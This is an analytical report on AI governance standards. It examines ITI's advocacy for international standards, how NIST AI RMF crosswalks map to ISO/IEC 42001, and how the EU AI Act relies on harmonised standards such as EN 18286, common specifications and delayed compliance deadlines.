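According to NIST, one of its first two crosswalks covered ISO/IEC 23894, and its plans for further work listed ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005. NIST's crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs items in the AI RMF with numbered clauses. Some pairs fit well. For instance, NIST pairs the item on ongoing monitoring and periodic review with clauses that require an organisation to repeat its risk and impact assessments. Other pairs are looser. The AI RMF expects organisations to manage risk through "transparent policies, procedures, and other controls", which NIST pairs with clauses on assessing and treating risk. In the published standard,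 those clauses require an organisation to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which links ISO/IEC 42001 to a Singaporean framework for testing AI, is coarser in places. It matches five controls, on documenting data, tools, computing, staff and other resources, to a single item in the testing framework. A crosswalk like this can help a company find and reuse work it has already done. It does not establish that a company that satisfies one framework also satisfies the other, so the hiring-tool firm could not expect an auditor to certify it on the basis of its AI RMF paperwork alone.

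ITI recognised that crosswalks are a second-best solution. In 2024 it argued that if NIST contributed its work directly to international standards, this would "reduce the need to continually develop crosswalks" and save the time of a limited number of American experts. According to InsuranceNewsNet, ITI told NIST in January 2026 that companies had practical difficulty applying several overlapping frameworks at once and struggled to see how even NIST's own documents fitted together. ITI asked for guidance on building one governance structure that would meet the requirements of several frameworks. Some of the duplication that ITI wants international standards to remove therefore comes from within the United States.

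ISO/IEC 42001 has a scoping step that lets organisations decide which of their AI systems the standard covers. In 2022 ITI said that the AI RMF should ideally allow the same choice. This keeps costs down for a company with hundreds of minor AI systems, but it also lets a company leave its riskiest product outside the certificate.

The standard does much less to help organisations decide how much risk is too much, a concern ITI had raised throughout NIST's work on the AI RMF. In 2022, ITI complained that criteria for this were "still missing" from the framework's second draft. ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to have such criteria, but it leaves their content to the organisation and refers to other standards for things to consider. ITI was still asking for help with thresholds in 2024, when it pointed out that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, unlike the AI RMF, had recognised standards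 for each of its categories. The hiring-tool firm could follow the AI RMF, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have no agreed way to tell whether an eight-point gap was acceptable.

AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human instruction, have widened the gap. Schlenoff, who works on robotics standards, noted in slides for an ANSI summit that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. The timeline in his slides runs to February 2026. A company can include its agents in an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, but it has to devise the tests for them itself.

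### Adoption and evidence of benefit

The United States adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in 2024, as INCITS's *Information Technology* (2024) records. India did the same that July. Europe's standards bodies followed, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of the European text. Adoption turns an international standard into a national or regional one, but it does not oblige anyone to follow the standard or show how many companies do.

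INCITS also promoted ISO/IEC 42001 to potential users, holding an online workshop on how to use it five weeks after ITI's letter. INCITS's *Unlocking the Power of AI Management Systems* (2024) said participants would learn to document their work on responsible AI and "meet the growing body of regulatory requirements". That promises more than anything in ITI's letter, and although ITI runs INCITS, the wording is INCITS's own. A management system can help a company track its legal duties, but the standard cannot guarantee that the company meets them.

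The rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came later (ISO/IEC, 2025). They are meant to make audits of AI management systems more consistent, and they build on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers who started before 2025 had only the general standard and their own judgement, so two early certificates may reflect quite different levels of scrutiny. ISO/IEC 42006 should narrow those differences, though audits under it still assess only how an organization manages AI.

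It is harder to tell whether certification changes how companies behave. Adams's *Lessons from businesses adopting the world's first AI Management System standard* describes 16 in-depth interviews that BSI conducted with early adopters. Such interviews can show how companies applied the standard and what they found difficult. But early adopters probably already took AI governance more seriously than most companies, and BSI has a commercial interest in certification. A better test would follow certified companies and similar uncertified ones over time, and compare how often they check their systems for bias and whether they delay a release when a check fails.

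## ITI's opposition to separate standards regimes

ITI objects when a government writes its own AI standards, or recognises only those of its own region, in a field where international bodies are already working. Its fullest statement of this objection concerns the European Union and dates from August 2021, four months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

### How the AI Act uses standards

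The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, but leaves out most of the technical detail. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, to supply the detail in standards, which their joint committee JTC 21 drafts. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Systems that meet this harmonised standard are then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

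The presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses, and an authority can still rebut it. Suppose the firm with the hiring tool follows a harmonised standard on record-keeping. An inspector would assume its logs are adequate, but the firm would still have to show by other means that the tool is accurate.

Firms may ignore harmonised standards, but some face a legal disadvantage if they do. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. When such a product is also a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. Applying an international standard that the EU has not cited does not meet this condition.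 In these cases, ITI is right to complain that standards are voluntary only in name.

Common specifications are technical requirements adopted by the Commission, and following them gives the same presumption. Article 41 of the Act allows them only if the Commission has requested a harmonised standard and either no standards organisation accepted the request or the standard missed its deadline, does not comply with the request, or does not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal, and none likely to appear there within a reasonable time. A provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject in the Official Journal, it must repeal the specification.

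### ITI's objections in 2021

The proposal ITI read in 2021 gave the Commission a wider power. By ITI's account, the Commission could act whenever harmonised standards did not exist or did too little to protect fundamental rights. ITI warned that the Commission could develop its own specifications outside the open, consensus-based system, which would "severely limit the participation of relevant international experts". The final conditions partly meet this objection because standards bodies now get the first attempt. But if that attempt fails, the Commission only has to consult an advisory forum while drafting, and the experts who would have written the standard lose their say over the text.

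ITI also objected to how the Commission reviewed standards before citing them. It traced the problem partly to the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* ruling, in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. The Commission relied on outside experts, known as HAS consultants, to check drafts. ITI complained that they stepped in late, after committees had already spent considerable time and money reaching consensus, and applied their checks "often in a seemingly arbitrary manner". The result was delay and, in some cases, European standards that differed from the international ones. According to ITI, some ISO and IEC committees were reconsidering whether to develop standards jointly with the Europeans. It asked the Commission to review the system or, if it kept the consultants, to fund them properly.

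ITI also complained that where EU law requires an outside assessment, a "notified body" established in the EU has to carry it out. It wanted the EU to accept results from accredited laboratories elsewhere, through existing international schemes in which accreditation bodies review one another's work. Governments would then not have to negotiate agreements with each other. ITI largely lost this argument, because the final AI Act lets foreign bodies do these assessments only where the EU has such an agreement with their country. The loss probably matters less for AI than for many physical products, since the Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems.

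ITI proposed that the EU draw on a wider range of standards. Besides ISO and IEC, it named the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, the engineers' association IEEE, and 3GPP, which develops standards for mobile networks. It warned that Europe could otherwise run short of standards. Companies had already struggled to show compliance with an updated law on radio equipment because harmonised standards were not ready, and AI standards were less mature. ITI also pointed to more than 80 countries with technical rules on product safety, electromagnetic interference and telecommunications. Many of these rules are based on national standards that differ from global norms, but ITI did not estimate the cost of those differences.

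ITI still praised the European system's reliance on self-assessment, and it held up ETSI, the third European standards organisation, as a model because ETSI welcomes experts from outside Europe.

In a letter of 8 September 2021, ITI (2021) raised the same issue with NIST, which was starting work on its AI RMF. ITI said the AI Act was probably the most important potential regulation for NIST to keep in mind, and read parts of it as relying exclusively on European standards. It advised NIST to think about how its own framework might be affected if the EU went ahead with common specifications. It did not explain what NIST should change, but it recommended building on SC 42's work, including the management system standard that became ISO/IEC 42001, which it expected to cover bias, fairness, safety and privacy.

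### Whether international standards cover people's rights

The main case against simply adopting international texts comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The JRC's 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which gives its authors' views and not necessarily the Commission's, argued that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The AI Act, by contrast, is supposed to protect individuals.

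The hiring tool shows why this could matter. If it wrongly ranks women lower, the firm risks a lawsuit and losing customers, while an applicant risks losing a job without ever learning why. A firm that considers only its own risk might tolerate a bias that applicants are unlikely to detect. However, risk assessments under ISO/IEC 42001 also cover harm to individuals and society, though each firm sets its own limits.

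The JRC's verdict on international standards varied by subject. It found that ISO/IEC standards on risk management take a "very different approach" from the Act, and it listed several gaps in those on data quality. But it thought a forthcoming ISO/IEC standard on transparency could be a solid foundation. It also saw uses for existing information security controls and for ISO's general guidance on conformity assessment. Judging standards subject by subject in this way is better than having a general preference for either international or European ones.

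Another difficulty is how specific a standard has to be. According to the JRC, a document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. ITI had asked NIST in September 2021 for a framework that focuses on outcomes and avoids technically prescriptive measures. These positions are closer than they sound, because the JRC accepted that no general standard can set an accuracy threshold for every AI system and wanted clear criteria for choosing and justifying one. The criteria still have to be firm enough for an assessor to reject a poorly chosen threshold, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide such criteria.

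In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna (2023) defended the common specifications that ITI opposed. Like EDRi, she doubted that standards bodies are equipped to settle questions of rights. An EU law on watercraft sets noise limits in decibels, whereas the AI Act requires only an "appropriate level of accuracy" of some systems. Galvagna suggested, as one way to improve democratic control, that the Commission could use common specifications to deal with rights that harmonised standards neglect.

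Galvagna's evidence came from a small number of interviews, and she offered common specifications as one option to explore. The Commission is more accountable to the public than JTC 21 is. But the European Parliament does not vote on common specifications, which go to a committee of national governments, and officials drafting on their own could hear from fewer outsiders than a standards committee does. ITI worries that international engineers are absent from standards-setting, while Galvagna worries about the absence of civil society. Publishing drafts and answering comments on them would partly address both concerns.

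### Why the EU did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The EU did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 as support for this requirement, although it was an obvious candidate because it came out before the Act was final. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, whose title includes the words "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes".

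The JRC's brief described ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, although some of its clauses were relevant and the new standard could refer to them. Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act, covers the whole life of each high-risk product and includes monitoring after sale. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, lets a firm choose which of its products to include.

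CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026 and that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, dates the formal adoption to 12 July and lists the standard as harmonised from 14 October, after a Commission decision. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Europe's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself give a presumption of conformity.

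The hiring-tool firm would therefore have to repeat some of its work. It could reuse many of its ISO/IEC 42001 records, but would have to check them against EN 18286 and fill the gaps. The 2026 amendments reduce this work slightly by letting small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. ITI predicted this kind of duplication, which is a real burden for a company that sells in many countries. The alternative was to presume that firms met a legal duty because they followed a standard that does not fully address it.

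### Late standards and later deadlines

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into certain regulated products. The JRC had warned that providers needed the standards well before then. As the date approached, even EN 18286 had only just appeared, and the EU postponed the duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 and AI in regulated products until August 2028.

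In the preamble to that law, the European Union (2026) acknowledged that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time.

ITI was therefore right to forecast a shortage, but the reasons for the shortage give less support to its remedy. JTC 21 was free to adopt ISO and IEC texts, and some of its 37 listed projects were adopted international standards. According to the JRC, work was slow because experts struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, "testing the limits of decision-making processes". ITI also recommends working by consensus among interested parties. It told NIST in September 2021 that there was "no real consensus around what fairness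 looks like" in AI, and moving the discussion to SC 42 would not have produced that consensus.

Accepting ISO/IEC 42001 outright would have given providers a quality management standard about two and a half years sooner. But quality management was only one of ten areas in the Commission's request. Providers would still have lacked harmonised standards for managing risks to people, checking data and measuring accuracy, so the EU would probably have had to postpone the deadlines anyway.

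ITI has a stronger case on late review. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission wrote that late rejections and revisions had been common when it relied on HAS consultants. For the AI Act, it uses its own experts instead. Seven officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed all the existing drafts in February 2025. EN 18286 went from adoption to legal effect in three months, which is encouraging, though it is only one standard. The Commission solved much of the problem by involving officials earlier in the drafting. ITI had asked for faster and more consistent checks but had not proposed this method.

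ITI's fear of common specifications has so far proved less justified. The 2026 law left Article 41 unchanged, and the EU responded to the delay by giving standards bodies more time. It also told the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The Commission seems not to have used its power to write common specifications for high-risk AI. Such powers could become more routine, though, because the Commission proposed in May 2025 to add a similar fallback to a wide range of product laws.

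### Free access to standards

If harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the *James Elliott* ruling held, people have a strong claim to read them without paying. ITI's 2021 response did not discuss this consequence. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required their disclosure.

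This creates a problem for ISO and IEC, which sell their standards and whose texts form the basis of many European ones. In late 2024 they sued the Commission in the EU's General Court over the release of standards containing their material. The dispute matters for ITI's advice because the more international standards the EU cites in law, the more of them the public can ask to read for free, and the more income their publishers stand to lose. ISO and IEC could respond by withholding texts from European use, which would make the EU rely more on its own standards.

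Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both rulings when it complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy of JTC 21's work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission answered that it monitors the process but that private organisations draft the standards. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards meaningfully before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. Her finding supports the European system's checks on the finished text but is less reassuring about the drafting, where ITI says consensus standards have their main strength.

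### China and the United States

ITI has also criticized China's separate standards. In 2020 testimony to a US commission, it cited China's Wi-Fi and 3G standards as warnings. ITI was more restrained in its September 2021 letter to NIST. It described draft Shenzhen rules with ethics provisions and a process for approving AI products and services, and said they might shed light on China's wider approach. ITI did not object to the approval process, although a local approval requirement could block foreign suppliers as effectively as a European testing rule. The letter may have been more restrained only because its purpose was to tell NIST what to watch.

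The United States is a better test of ITI's consistency, because NIST was writing its own framework. ITI supported that work, even though it said AI standards and best practices were still under development and a complete framework would be hard to build at the start. But ITI objected when European officials proposed to fill similar gaps themselves.

NIST developed the AI RMF through open consultation, and its use is voluntary, whereas a common specification has legal effect and a provider that departs from it has to justify doing so. ITI's position is therefore coherent if it objects to governments writing technical rules with legal force. Its willingness to accept government guidance fits that reading, but not a general objection to national frameworks.

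ITI also wants NIST to contribute its frameworks to international standards, and it asked the EU and the United States to commit jointly to basing regulation and public purchasing on such standards. Europe could similarly contribute EN 18286, which would be consistent with ITI's 2021 advice that the EU lead by developing international standards as well as using them. If SC 42 adopted the European text, companies might eventually need only one quality management system for both purposes. But SC 42's members would have to accept requirements designed around a European law, and many of their countries have no equivalent.
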